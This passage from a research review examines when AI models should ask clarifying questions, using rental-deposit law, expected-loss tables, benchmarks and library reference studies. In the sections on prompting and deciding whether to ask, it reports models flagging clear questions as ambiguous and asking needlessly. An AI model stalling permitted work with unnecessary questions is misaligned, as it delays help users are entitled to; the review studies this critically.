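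The main weakness for our purposes is that somebody has already chosen the rule. A system that starts with California's deposit rule can ask whether the tenant gave notice, but it has no reason to ask whether the home is in California. Once the place is known, the system can find missing facts about status and date by reading the rule, but it can miss a date if the condition is in another document, such as the lease cut-off in New York's amending act.

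### Comparing official sources

An assistant can learn from a search that the answer depends on jurisdiction before it chooses a rule. If the question is when a landlord must return a deposit, the assistant searches without naming a place, keeps the official pages, and records the jurisdiction, date, type of tenancy and deadline for each. If the deadlines are 21 days in California, 14 in New York, 30 in Texas and 10 in England, it needs to know which jurisdiction applies. When two texts from the same jurisdiction conflict, it compares their dates and the people they cover.

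If the search engine uses the person's location, it can hide the conflict between jurisdictions, because all the results may come from one state and agree with each other. The system should therefore run at least one search for each of several jurisdictions, by name. Agreement can also be misleading within a jurisdiction. For example, the two copies of England's deposit guidance give the same deadline for different kinds of tenancy.

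Having the pages doesn't guarantee that a model will make these comparisons. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), which concerns underspecified financial questions, stresses that retrieved text can be true and still belong to a different reading of the question. Similarly, an accurate page on California's deposit rules doesn't help a Texan.

*Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models with and without Wikipedia passages alongside each question. With the passages, six models became worse at recognising ambiguous questions and four became better. GPT-4o, for example, recognised 80.3% of them without the passages and 62.4% with them. The passages also made the models less likely to ask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a clarifying question in 2.3% of its replies to ambiguous questions without the passages and in 0.3% with them. The researchers suggest that models treat a relevant passage as a sign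 that the question is answerable. Most of these models are older, and results with Wikipedia passages may not carry over to statutes. Still, a team that adds search to its assistant should check that this doesn't make unstated assumptions more common, and should have the system compare jurisdictions as an explicit step.

### Asking a model whether the question is complete

Classifiers are the cheapest option once somebody has labelled the training data. SituatedQA trained BERT, a small language model that predates ChatGPT, to predict whether a question depends on time or place. The larger version was 93.8% accurate for time and 80.7% for place, while people scored 94% and 84% on samples of 50 questions. The classifier found 84.7% of the questions that depended on place, but about three in ten of the questions it flagged didn't.

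Those figures may overstate the classifier's performance, because the place questions were made by deleting place names, and a leftover "we" could help the classifier identify some of them. The classifier also cannot look anything up. SituatedQA notes that one has to know the history of Kazakhstan to judge whether the answer to a question about its capital has changed. Similarly, the words "rent-stabilised flat in Queens" don't indicate that the date of the lease matters.

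Prompting needs no training data. *Knowing but Not Showing* prompts a model to label a question ambiguous or unambiguous, explain why and list the possible interpretations. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions but also 51.8% of the unambiguous ones. GPT-4 was biased towards labelling questions unambiguous. It flagged only 15.0% of the ambiguous questions but correctly labelled 94.1% of the unambiguous ones.

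Averaging the two success rates for each of the ten models gives between 51% and 62%, where random guessing would give 50%. Most of the models were therefore poor at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones, although the paper's title credits models with recognising ambiguity. Some apparent errors may be faults in the labels. The questions came from AmbigQA, where Lee and colleagues found 206 questions that earlier work treated as ambiguous although their answers were compatible. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, which people can answer with a mountain, a state or a country.

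False alarms lead to unnecessary questions. GPT-4.1 also judged questions rewritten to include the missing detail, and it accepted only 47.8% of them as unambiguous. An assistant that relied on this prompt might ask a tenant for more information even after she had named the city.

Letting a model decide whether to ask can work even less well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B financial questions and a prompt that allowed it to ask or answer. Some of the questions left out the year. The model asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. It is small and from 2024, so a current model may do better, but a team should measure both rates before trusting a prompt.

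It might help to ask the model for two places, dates or statuses for which the correct answers differ, instead of asking whether the question is ambiguous. This narrower prompt applies SituatedQA's definition in a single call. It also gives the team the name of the missing fact and a claim they can check, such as "21 days in California, 30 in Texas".

### Finding the right missing fact

Noticing a gap and identifying the missing fact are partly separate skills. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests both with problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. In the logic problems, the model receives rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and a few facts about her. It must then choose the question whose answer would settle whether Alice has some other property. The other problems involve school mathematics and planning how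 to stack blocks.

A system can find the right question by searching backwards from the answer it needs. It finds the rules that could produce that answer, then follows the facts those rules require until it reaches one that nobody has supplied. For the deposit, the deadline depends on the place. In New York, it also depends on the type of tenancy and, if the home is rent-stabilised, on the date of the lease. A tenant who mentions a "rent-stabilised flat in Queens" has supplied the first two facts, so the system asks for the lease date.

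The models, from 2024 and early 2025, did well on mathematics and badly on the rest. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 98% of the mathematics problems written as equations, but for only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the block problems. An inability to solve the complete problems doesn't explain the logic result. When the researchers kept only the logic problems that a model could solve with all the facts, its score for choosing questions rose by at most about one percentage point.

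The researchers also mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to answer "not sure" when a fact was missing. Of the block problems, 41.8% were incomplete, but GPT-4o answered "not sure" for just 0.7%. Recognising that a fact was missing correlated only weakly with choosing the right one (0.09 for logic and 0.11 for blocks, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so a team should score the two skills separately.

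Huang and colleagues extended these tests to problems with several missing facts and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On the logic problems, the models now mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time. Every problem was missing something, so the test didn't measure how often they would mistake a complete problem for an incomplete one. The models were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

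Choosing the facts was harder still. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three, and telling the models how many to pick helped only a little. The deposit question can also be missing three facts. It may be easier than an invented logic puzzle, since a model can draw on what it has learned about tenancy law, but an assistant that asks only for the state would make the same kind of mistake.

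On logic problems, a model that asked an irrelevant first question could usually recover if its second was useful, gathering enough information almost as often as if it had started well. The order still matters when one fact determines which others are relevant. In problems based on medical decision trees, asking in the wrong order made the final answer less accurate, even when the model eventually obtained every fact it needed. For questions about deposits, the assistant should establish the location first, because rent stabilisation is irrelevant to a tenant in Houston.

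Conventional software is very good at finding missing facts once the rules are in a suitable form. In QuestBench, a simple program that followed the rules up to ten steps back found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems, about twice the score of the best language model. A team could therefore use a language model to extract the conditions from official texts, have people check them, and leave the search to a program. This takes much more preparation than writing a prompt, and the team has to keep the rules current. Rules from before November 2025, for example, would not lead the program to ask a rent-stabilised tenant when the lease began.

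## Deciding whether to ask, assume or answer for several cases

An assistant that notices a missing fact can ask for it, answer for the most likely case and say which case it assumed, or answer for several cases. The best choice depends on how likely a guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much trouble a question would cause.

### Comparing the costs

A team can compare the options roughly with six estimates:

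- *p*: the chance that the best single answer is right
- *L*: the loss from a wrong answer
- *c*: the cost of asking, mainly the user's time and patience
- *r*: the chance that the user replies usefully
- *d*: the cost of a longer, conditional answer
- *u*: the chance that the user picks the wrong case from a conditional answer

The table shows the expected loss from each option when *p* = 0.6, *c* = 5, *r* = 0.9, *d* = 3 and *u* = 0.1. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

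| Option | Expected cost | *L* = 100 | *L* = 20 | *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume one case | (1 − *p*)*L* | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Give a conditional answer | *d* + *uL* | 13 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Ask | *c* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L* | 9 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

When the assistant asks, every user has to deal with the question, which counts as a loss of 5. One user in ten doesn't reply usefully and gets the best guess, which is wrong four times in ten. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 9.

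The assistant should ask when the loss *L* is 100, which might represent a tenant missing the deadline to challenge an eviction. It should state an assumption and answer when *L* is 5, which might represent a wasted trip to a library closed for a public holiday. The conditional answer is the best choice when *L* is between 10 and about 33.

The first row is calculated as if users never notice a wrong assumption. That is realistic when the assistant doesn't state the assumption, but a Texan who reads "In California, it's 21 days" can object. If nine in ten such users object, with a loss of 5 each, stating the assumption has an expected loss of 0.4 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) = 5.8 when *L* is 100, which is lower than for asking. If fewer than about eight in ten object, asking has the lower expected loss. Users also need to know whether the assumption is true. Most people know which state they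 rented in, but a tenant in Queens may not know whether her flat is rent-stabilised.

Some wrong answers do more harm than others, which a single figure for *L* doesn't reflect. Suppose a user has lost a civil case, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a federal agency was a party, which would extend the time to appeal from 30 days to 60. Answering "You have 60 days" could lose the user the appeal. If we set that loss at 100, the expected loss is 40. Answering "File within 30 days to be safe" causes at most some unnecessary haste. If we set that loss at 5, the expected loss is 3. The best single answer is therefore the one with the lowest expected loss, which isn't always the one most likely to be right. Quoting the shortest possible deadline works when the user has to meet it. If the landlord has to meet it, the tenant might complain too early.

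### Pooling places that share an answer

The estimate *p* is the chance that the answer is right, which can be much higher than the chance that the assistant has guessed the right place. Suppose a tenant asks, "Does my landlord have to list what he deducted from my deposit?" The assistant estimates a 40% chance that the home is in California, 30% Texas, 20% New York and 10% England. All three states generally require an itemised list, but England might not, so the assistant can add the probabilities for the three states to get *p* = 0.9 for "yes".

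Pooling changes the decision. With *L* = 20 and the other numbers as before, an assistant that treated each place separately would use *p* = 0.4. Its expected loss would be 12 from assuming, 5 from giving a conditional answer and 6.2 from asking, so it would give a conditional answer. After pooling, the expected loss from assuming is only 2, so the assistant should answer for American landlords and say that it is doing so.

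The same tenant might then ask how long the landlord has to return the deposit. Each of the four places has a different limit, so none can be grouped together and *p* falls back to 0.4. The assistant therefore has to regroup the places by answer for each question.

Pooling also explains why an assistant shouldn't just ask the question that would reduce its uncertainty most. In the example, the entropy of the place is 1.85 bits, but the entropy of the answer about itemised lists is 0.47 bits. Most of what the assistant would learn by asking for the place wouldn't affect the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of methods that choose questions by information gain.

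### Having the model estimate the value of a question

Decision theorists call the expected improvement from learning a fact its value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a procedure that a language model can follow during a conversation. The model lists the possible situations, gives each a probability *b*(*θ*), and finds the action with the highest expected utility:

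*V*(*b*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *b*(*θ*) *U*(*θ*, *a*)

For each question *q* it might ask, it then imagines the possible replies *y*, revises its probabilities after each one, and averages the value of the best action that follows:

Net value of *q* = Σ *p*(*y* | *q*, *b*) *V*(*b* after *y*) − *V*(*b*) − *c*

The model asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive. Otherwise it answers.

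When *L* is 100, the best response without a question is the conditional answer, with a value of −13. A useful reply raises the value to 0. If the user doesn't reply usefully, the assistant can still give the conditional answer instead of guessing, so the average value after asking is 0.1 × (−13) = −1.3. Asking therefore raises the average value by 11.7, or by 6.7 after subtracting the penalty of 5 for asking. When *L* is 20, the same calculation gives 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

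Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correctly guessing one of 100 animals earned 1 point, while correctly diagnosing one of 15 diseases earned 10, so that a method had to account for the stakes as well as its uncertainty. They compared the procedure with asking no questions, asking a fixed number, prompting the model to decide when to ask, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The procedure matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking, even though they had tuned the confidence thresholds by hand for each task.

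Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free, but this is true only in that nobody has to tune a threshold. Someone still chose 1 point for an animal, 10 for a diagnosis and the penalty for asking a question. For legal questions, a team would have to decide how much worse it is for a user to miss an appeal than to read one more message.

REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, compares the value of asking with the value of answering and perhaps being corrected by the user. Asking often had no advantage when a simulated user could easily correct the answer. But a simulated user that knows which answer it wants can recognise a wrong one. A tenant asks about the deadline because she doesn't know it, so she can't tell that "21 days" is wrong for where she lives unless the assistant adds "in California".

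In another test, the assistant planned household tasks to suit a person's preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. Ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, asked less often when the researchers increased the reasoning effort, so a team can't rely on more reasoning to make a model ask.

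Both methods depend on the model's own probabilities, which is a serious weakness when the model strongly favors one country by default. Suppose the true chance of California is 60%, but the model puts it at 95%. With *L* = 100, it calculates an expected loss of 5 for assuming and 5.5 for asking, so it assumes California. The true expected loss from assuming is 40. A team could reduce this error by starting from the actual distribution of its users' locations, or by giving the model fixed probabilities for questions with no clues about location.

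Looking only one question ahead can also make a useful question appear worthless when two facts matter together, as rent stabilisation and the lease date do in New York. If most rent-stabilised leases are recent, the best guess remains 14 days even after the tenant says her lease is rent-stabilised. Asking about rent stabilisation therefore has no value in a one-step calculation, even though it is useful when the assistant can follow it with a question about the lease date.

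*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the basic idea to design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. Under these principles, software should consider its uncertainty about a user's goals and use dialogue to resolve the important parts, taking account of the burden of asking. The researchers train assistants to keep their questions within the effort users choose to spend. This suggests letting *c* vary, since someone preparing for a court hearing will probably accept more questions than someone in a supermarket queue. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models when people themselves ask, using expected regret, which is how much worse a choice is likely to turn out than the best one.

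### What developers' rules say about asking

Some developers publish rules that make similar trade-offs without the algebra. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires an assistant to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against "the inconvenience of asking the user". The assistant should first look for the missing information in the conversation or in trusted sources. It should usually attempt an answer and mention what would help it give a better one, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear.

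Two of OpenAI's examples resemble the problem of a missing jurisdiction. When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. OpenAI treats asking whether the user meant New York or Minnesota as a mistake. When a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the assistant should ask which team or cover all of them, unless it remembers that the user supports one.

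None of the examples in that part of the document concerns law. If a tenant in "Rochester" asked about a deposit, the two possible places would be the same as in the college example, but a wrong guess would do more harm. The case for asking is therefore much stronger under OpenAI's test. Stating the assumption might still be enough, since the tenant surely knows which Rochester she lived in.

These passages come from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August 2026 that mostly concerned other subjects, such as teenagers and questions with false premises, but also included some small changes the notes don't describe. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 version that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

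Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also lists asking more clarifying questions than necessary as a fault, at least in simple tasks where the model acts for the user. A team that adopted this wording would need to specify that a missing jurisdiction counts as ambiguity. The bare deposit question isn't ambiguous in the narrow sense, because the tenant knows what she means.

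Microsoft gives a simpler example in its guidelines for designing AI products. If an assistant isn't sure whom to phone, asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less trouble than calling the wrong person. A phone call is hard to undo, whereas an answer about California law does no harm until someone acts on it. A stated assumption is therefore safer in conversation than in a task the assistant carries out itself, such as filing a form.

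### Signals that can replace a question

An assistant may be able to raise *p* without asking, because users often reveal where they are. These signals can each be wrong in different ways, and some expose more about the user than a question would.

| Signal | When it misleads | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | the user has turned to another home, or is asking for a friend | low, since the user has just supplied the fact |
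| Stored memory | the user has moved, or several people share the account | high for facts such as health or immigration status |
| Device location | the user is travelling or has moved, or a VPN hides the location | high if precise, especially if the user doesn't know the assistant has it |
| Currency | several countries use dollars, and pounds don't distinguish England from Scotland | very low |
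| Named court or agency | a national body may apply different rules in different regions | low, unless the name reveals something sensitive, as an immigration court does |
| Language | many countries share it, and migrants use it abroad | low, though the assistant may offend by guessing a nationality |

Earlier messages are usually the best place to find the relevant jurisdiction. If someone has spent ten minutes discussing a flat in San Diego, there is no need to ask where it is. The assistant still has to notice a change of subject, such as "My sister has the same problem", because the sister may rent in another state.

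An agency's name can be strong evidence of a user's country but weak evidence of their region. HMRC, the British tax authority, collects income tax throughout the UK, but Scotland sets its own rates for some kinds of income. An assistant that relies only on a mention of HMRC may therefore give the user the wrong tax band. Similarly, a mention of the IRS shows that US federal tax rules apply but doesn't identify the state.

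Whether to trust a device's location depends on the question. For "Is today a public holiday?", the phone's location is probably what matters. For a question about a rental deposit, it can be misleading, because people often ask after they have moved. Suppose the phone is in Texas and *L* = 100. If 95% of people who ask this question are still in the state where they rented, the expected loss is 5 for assuming Texas and 5.5 for asking. If only 80% are, it is 20 for assuming Texas, 13 for a conditional answer and 7 for asking. The assistant should ask in the second case, even though the location is equally precise in both.

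Memory has a similar problem. OpenAI's example of remembering a baseball fan's team works because fans rarely change teams, but tenants move often. A product that stores "lives in Texas" should also store when it learned this. Even a recent entry may be wrong for the deposit question, because it could refer to the tenant's new home rather than the one the deposit was for.

As Wang and Suresh argue, language shouldn't determine the jurisdiction by itself. It can add a little to other evidence, but the assistant must not count the same evidence twice. Someone who grew up in Mexico may write in Spanish and mention an old address there, but both reflect where they grew up and neither shows where they rent now.

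An assistant also should not infer a sensitive status from indirect clues. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against unfounded assumptions about a user's age. The same caution makes sense for immigration status or disability, where a guess may insult the user if it is wrong or alarm them if it is right.

Using a signal such as device location isn't obviously more private than asking. Users who are asked have to type the fact, but they see the request and can refuse. Reading the device's location saves them the typing, but they may not know it is happening. A team can limit the exposure by passing the model only the state or country instead of coordinates. The assistant should also name the signal it relied on, as in "Your device seems to be in Texas, so this is the Texas rule", so that users can see what information the product used and correct it.

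### The case against asking

Every question delays the answer, mostly for people who would have received a correct one anyway. With *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9, asking 1,000 users prevents 360 wrong answers. With *p* = 0.98, it prevents only 18, so the assistant asks about 56 people for each one it prevents. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste users' time and may be better replaced by stated assumptions. This is a fair objection to asking by habit, but it is weak when the answers differ widely and the stakes are high.

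A second objection is that some users will leave. The formula for asking assumes that users who don't reply still get a guess, but those who close the page get nothing. If one in ten users leaves, at a loss of 100 each, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. The expected loss from the conditional answer is 13, so the decision changes. With these numbers, a bare question is better only if more than 92% of users reply. A team should therefore measure the reply rate in its own product, with separate figures for long questions, sensitive questions and second questions.

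The usual remedy is to give some of the answer before asking, for example by setting out the main cases and then asking which applies. Every user has to read the longer answer and the question, but the one in ten who leave still have something to use. If one in ten of those who leave picks the wrong case, the total is 3 + 5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 9. OpenAI likewise recommends doing preliminary work while asking, where possible.

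The assistant can't list the rules for all fifty states, so it should start with advice that is safe in every state likely to apply. That advice is useful even if the user never replies. For a tenant waiting for a deposit, it could write, "Send your landlord your new address in writing and keep a copy. Where was the home?" In Texas, the landlord doesn't have to pay until he has that address in writing. In California, the letter may be unnecessary, but it does no harm.

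Opening with what is true in every jurisdiction works less well when that information is too general to help, as in "Deposit rules vary by location." If an assistant has nothing more useful to put first, it should start with the clarifying question.

Urgency is the strongest reason not to begin with a question. A person whose friend has stopped breathing should call an ambulance immediately. The assistant can write, "Call your local emergency number now. It's 911 in the US and Mexico, and 112 in Spain," and then explain what to do until help arrives. This conditional answer has a very low *u*, because people usually know which country they are in. Askell and colleagues require Claude by default to give basic safety information or refer users to emergency services whenever life is at risk, even if the business running the product has restricted what Claude may discuss.

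Legal emergencies need more care because the user may have only minutes to act, and the right authority to call may depend on the country. When a tenant says her landlord is changing the locks, the assistant can first tell her to get to safety if anyone is threatening her, and to photograph the door and keep any messages. It should then ask where she is so it can tell her which law applies and whom to call.

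Sometimes nobody is there to reply, as when a company sends an assistant thousands of questions overnight and stores the responses in a spreadsheet. Then *r* is zero, and asking is worse than assuming by *c*. In one of OpenAI's examples, a program requests translated code and nothing else, so the assistant should choose a sensible setting and note it in a comment instead of asking. For a legal question in a spreadsheet, it should state the jurisdiction it assumed or answer for several cases, so that a person can check later.

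### An early view from lawyers

Lawyers usually ask about a client's situation before they advise, and some would like chatbots to do the same. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) held seven workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, including attorneys, law teachers and students. The researchers had collected 33 cases, mostly about family law, crime, housing and employment, from an online advice forum and from legal practice. Each participant chose two to four cases, picked or wrote a suitable response, and explained the choice to the group.

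The experts identified 25 considerations, including the user's location, age, nationality and immigration status. One said that the analysis of a lease depends on where the property is. Several worried about chatbots giving advice based on incomplete facts. The most promising remedy they discussed was follow-up questions, which they compared to a lawyer's first call or intake meeting. One participant doubted that users would benefit from a system that would "vomit a whole lot of knowledge". This is a reasonable warning against conditional answers that cover all fifty states.

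Others worried that users' answers could be used against them. Conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer, so a court could order the provider to hand them over. If an assistant asks a tenant whether she has sublet her flat, her answer may become evidence against her. Naming her state reveals much less, and it is often all the assistant needs.

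Another worry was the line between legal information, which anyone may give, and legal advice, which many places reserve for licensed lawyers. One expert objected that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them would "make the AI become your lawyer". Asking for the state and quoting its deadline seems clearly to be information, while asking ten questions about a stained carpet and then predicting who would win is much closer to advice.

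Cheong and colleagues report limited agreement among the lawyers in their workshops on how chatbots should respond. They recruited participants through mailing lists and personal contacts. Nearly all the participants worked in the US, and they were reacting to the chatbots of 2023. Those who used AI more were also more open to detailed, tailored responses. The workshops are therefore better evidence of what lawyers worry about than of how many favour clarifying questions.

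*To Advise or Not to Advise?*, a University of Washington summary of the same project, describes a hard case in which someone facing a drink-driving charge may be protected by DACA, a US programme that shields some people who arrived as children from deportation. A conviction could lead to deportation, so DACA status might completely change how the person should plead. According to the summary, it is unrealistic for an assistant to ask about DACA whenever someone mentions drink-driving. It recommends acknowledging that the answer may be incomplete.

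The assistant would do better to include a conditional warning, such as "If you aren't a US citizen, see an immigration lawyer before you plead, because a conviction could affect your right to stay." Suppose one in 500 people who ask about such a charge is in this position, and a bad plea means a loss of 10,000 for them. If the assistant ignores the possibility, the average loss per user is 20. Asking everyone reduces it to 7, with 5 for the question and 2 because one in ten doesn't reply usefully, but it makes people disclose their immigration status to a company. The conditional warning reduces it to 5, with 3 for the warning and 2 if one in ten of the people affected overlooks it. Unlike a general warning that details matter, it names the detail, and people can benefit from it without revealing their status.

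## Wording the question, and what library reference desks learned about asking

An assistant that has decided to ask still needs a question that will bring out the deciding fact, often from someone who doesn't know that the fact matters. Librarians have studied this problem in reference interviews for decades. Their research gives reasons why people's first questions can mislead, and some evidence that asking clarifying questions leads to better answers.

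### How a need turns into a question

Much of this research builds on Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor, who directed a college library in Massachusetts, interviewed librarians and information specialists for 60 to 90 minutes each about how they worked out what people wanted. The difficulty, he wrote, is that a reader has to describe "not something he knows, but rather something he does not know". He distinguished four levels of need, which the last column of this table applies to a tenant.

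| Level | What the person has | The tenant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | a need without words, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction | unease because the landlord has stopped replying |
| Conscious need | a rambling description in the person's own mind | "He's had the keys for weeks, he said something about the carpet, and I need that money for the new place" |
| Formalised need | a clear statement of the question | "Can I make my landlord pay my deposit back now?" |
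| Compromised need | a question recast to fit what the system can supply | "How long does a landlord have to return a deposit?" |

The librarian usually hears only the compromised version of a question, and Taylor thought the skill lay in working back towards the earlier ones. For example, if the landlord of the tenant in the table has already sent her a list of deductions for the carpet, knowing the deadline won't get her money back. She needs to know how to dispute the list.

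A reader's first request can be very different from what they need. In one of Taylor's examples, a reader asked the library to check whether a certain place existed, and the request turned into a search for information on rat repellents. He suggested that readers ask very specific questions as if they were ashamed to show their ignorance. One librarian advised being "eternally suspicious" of what people ask for first. People who have spent years typing short phrases into search engines may well do the same with an assistant.

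The librarians established five things during an interview: the subject, the reader's purpose, the reader's background, how the request fitted the library's system for organising material, and what sort of answer the reader would accept. For the tenant, the subject is deposits and the purpose might be to write to the landlord before the weekend. Her background includes the type of tenancy. Fitting her request to the material means knowing, for example, that the term for her flat in New York's statute is "dwelling unit". An acceptable answer could be a date, or a letter she can copy.

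Taylor considered the purpose probably the most critical of the five, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they want it. Asking about purpose suits a confused request better than a clear one. He had no figures on how often first questions were misleading, and he deliberately chose librarians whose readers brought substantial problems. A tenant who writes, "I moved out of my flat in San Diego a month ago and still don't have my deposit. Is my landlord late?" has already given the information needed to answer, so asking why she wants to know would only delay the reply.

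None of the five categories is specifically for place or date, perhaps because so much of the paper concerns engineering. One of his students wanted a definition of Gaussian curvature, which is the same everywhere. But a librarian in the study compared the interview to a game of chess in which only the librarian knows the rules, and that comparison fits legal questions well. A rent-stabilised tenant in Queens won't know to mention the date of her lease if she has never heard that the law changed in November 2025.

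### The Maryland surveys

Maryland's education department tested whether the way librarians talk to readers affects the answers they give. Dyson (1999), who worked for the department, describes the programme in *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service*. In 1983 the department asked 60 library branches the same 40 questions, half in person and half by telephone, without telling staff it was a test. Staff correctly answered only about 55% of the 2,400 questions. Other researchers had found similar rates, and librarians came to call this the 55 percent rule.

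Correct answers were associated with how librarians behaved in the conversation, but not with the size of the reference collection, the number of staff, how busy they were or how long they spent on a question. The department therefore designed a three-day course and trained more than 200 people from 14 library systems. Participants practised on real questions from readers, taking turns as librarian, reader and observer, and colleagues coached each other afterwards. In a second survey of the same 60 branches, trained librarians answered more than 77% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for untrained librarians.

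Maryland taught a set of behaviours that it called the Model Reference Behaviors. The Ohio Library Council's *Module 3* has a checklist of the same name, which may differ in detail from Maryland's. It covers being approachable, putting readers at ease, showing interest, listening, inquiring, searching, informing and following up. Under listening and inquiring, librarians should let the reader finish, paraphrase the request, ask open-ended questions and check that they have understood. At the end, they should ask, "Does this completely answer your question?"

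Dyson attributes the higher scores to the course, but she doesn't describe any random assignment. She also gives one combined score for 1983, so we can't tell whether the libraries that later sent staff on the course were already better than the others. If they had scored 60% that year and the others 50%, the trained group would have gained 17 points and the untrained group 10, which suggests an effect of 7 points. If both groups had started at 55%, the same calculation would give 17 points. The managers may have differed too, since the best-performing library had supervisors who strongly supported the new behaviours.

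By 1994, the lowest-scoring library system in Maryland did better than the highest-scoring one had in 1983. That is a large improvement, although much else can change in libraries over eleven years. The surveys support asking clarifying questions when it is taught together with the other behaviours in the course, but they can't show how much of the gain came from the questions and how much from, say, searching a second source.

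In *The Myth of Half Right Reference*, Dudak objects to the 55% figure itself. The original researchers counted a response as correct only if it contained the full answer. Dudak rescored the 1983 results and gave credit for other kinds of help.

| Response | Share of 2,400 | Original count | Dudak's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, with or without its source | 54.9% | correct | correct |
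| Source where the reader could find the answer | 10.1% | not correct | correct |
| Directions within the library that led to the answer | 8.4% | not correct | correct |
| No answer, but directions to somewhere outside | 7.3% | not correct | correct |
| Partial answer | 3.4% | not correct | partial |
| Directions within the library that didn't lead to the answer | 5.2% | not correct | incorrect |
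| Incorrect answer | 5.7% | not correct | incorrect |
| No answer and no directions | 5.0% | not correct | incorrect |

On this count, 80.7% of responses were correct and 15.9% incorrect. The change is reasonable for a library, where teaching someone to use a source is part of the job. Counting outside referrals as correct is a little generous, because the categories don't show whether those referrals led to an answer. Without them, the correct total is 73.4%.

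An assistant that promises answers should be scored by the stricter count. "Look in the Texas Property Code" is a true and fairly useful reply to a tenant in Houston, but she still has to find the 30 days herself. The recount also affects how to interpret the training result. If the course mostly turned referrals into direct answers, it made the service more convenient without preventing many mistakes. The overall scores of 77% and 60% don't show whether the course did this or reduced mistakes.

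### What happened when libraries moved to chat

Librarians often skip the reference interview. For *The Library Visit Study* (Nilsen, 2004), students of librarianship took their own questions to Canadian libraries and recorded what happened. A single clarifying question at any point counted as an interview, but staff conducted one in only 49% of 261 visits to a physical desk and 20% of 40 online exchanges.

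The online figure combines two very different services. Eight of the 15 chats included an interview (53%), but none of the 25 e-mail replies did. Librarians in chat therefore asked about as often as those at a desk, although the rate is very uncertain with so few chats. A clarifying question by e-mail can delay the answer by a day, which may be why nobody asked one.

When visitors to physical reference desks left dissatisfied, a common problem was that the librarian had taken their first question at face value. But in a later study of chat reference, clarifying questions were more common in chats that left users dissatisfied or neutral. *Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users* (Logan, Barrett and Pagotto, 2019) compared 217 of these chats with 256 that satisfied the user, all from a service shared by Ontario's universities.

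Their statistical model controlled for ten other behaviours, such as referring the user elsewhere. The coefficient for clarification was 0.679, so the odds of dissatisfaction were about twice as high (*e*^0.679 ≈ 1.97) when the librarian asked a clarifying question. For example, if 12% of users were dissatisfied when the librarian didn't ask a question, about 21% would be dissatisfied when the librarian did.

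This doesn't show that the questions caused the dissatisfaction. Librarians have more reason to ask questions when a request is muddled or difficult, and such requests are also harder to answer well, but the model didn't include a measure of difficulty. Logan and colleagues still regard clarifying questions as necessary. They suggest that users want librarians to understand them but don't want to spend time explaining themselves in writing. They also point out that the visitors in the Canadian library study had learned about reference interviews in class and may have expected one.

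In the same model, the odds of dissatisfaction were about half as high when the librarian showed interest or empathy, which is some reason to care about tone. Users can read irritation into ordinary sentences. One of Nilsen's students asked for information on a topic and received a reply beginning "There should be some information on". She thought the librarian was annoyed with her for not having looked.

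*Not Dead Yet!* (Radford and Connaway, 2013) compared 850 library chat sessions from 2004 to 2006 with 560 chat and instant-message sessions from 2010. According to AskAway, a Canadian library chat service that summarised the results, accuracy on simple factual questions rose to about 90%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the old 55%, because real users' questions may be easier than Maryland's test questions, which the researchers chose to be moderately difficult. Clarifying questions alone also can't explain the rise, since the web improved over those years.

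### Open, closed and neutral questions

Librarians classify their questions by how much freedom they give the patron in answering. Radford and Connaway (2007) collected examples from real library chats in *Are We Getting Warmer?* A closed question offers a fixed choice, as in "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, so this librarian was asking whether the patron wanted state or federal politicians, without using the words "state" or "federal." An open question lets patrons answer in their own words, as in "How are you hoping to use this information?"

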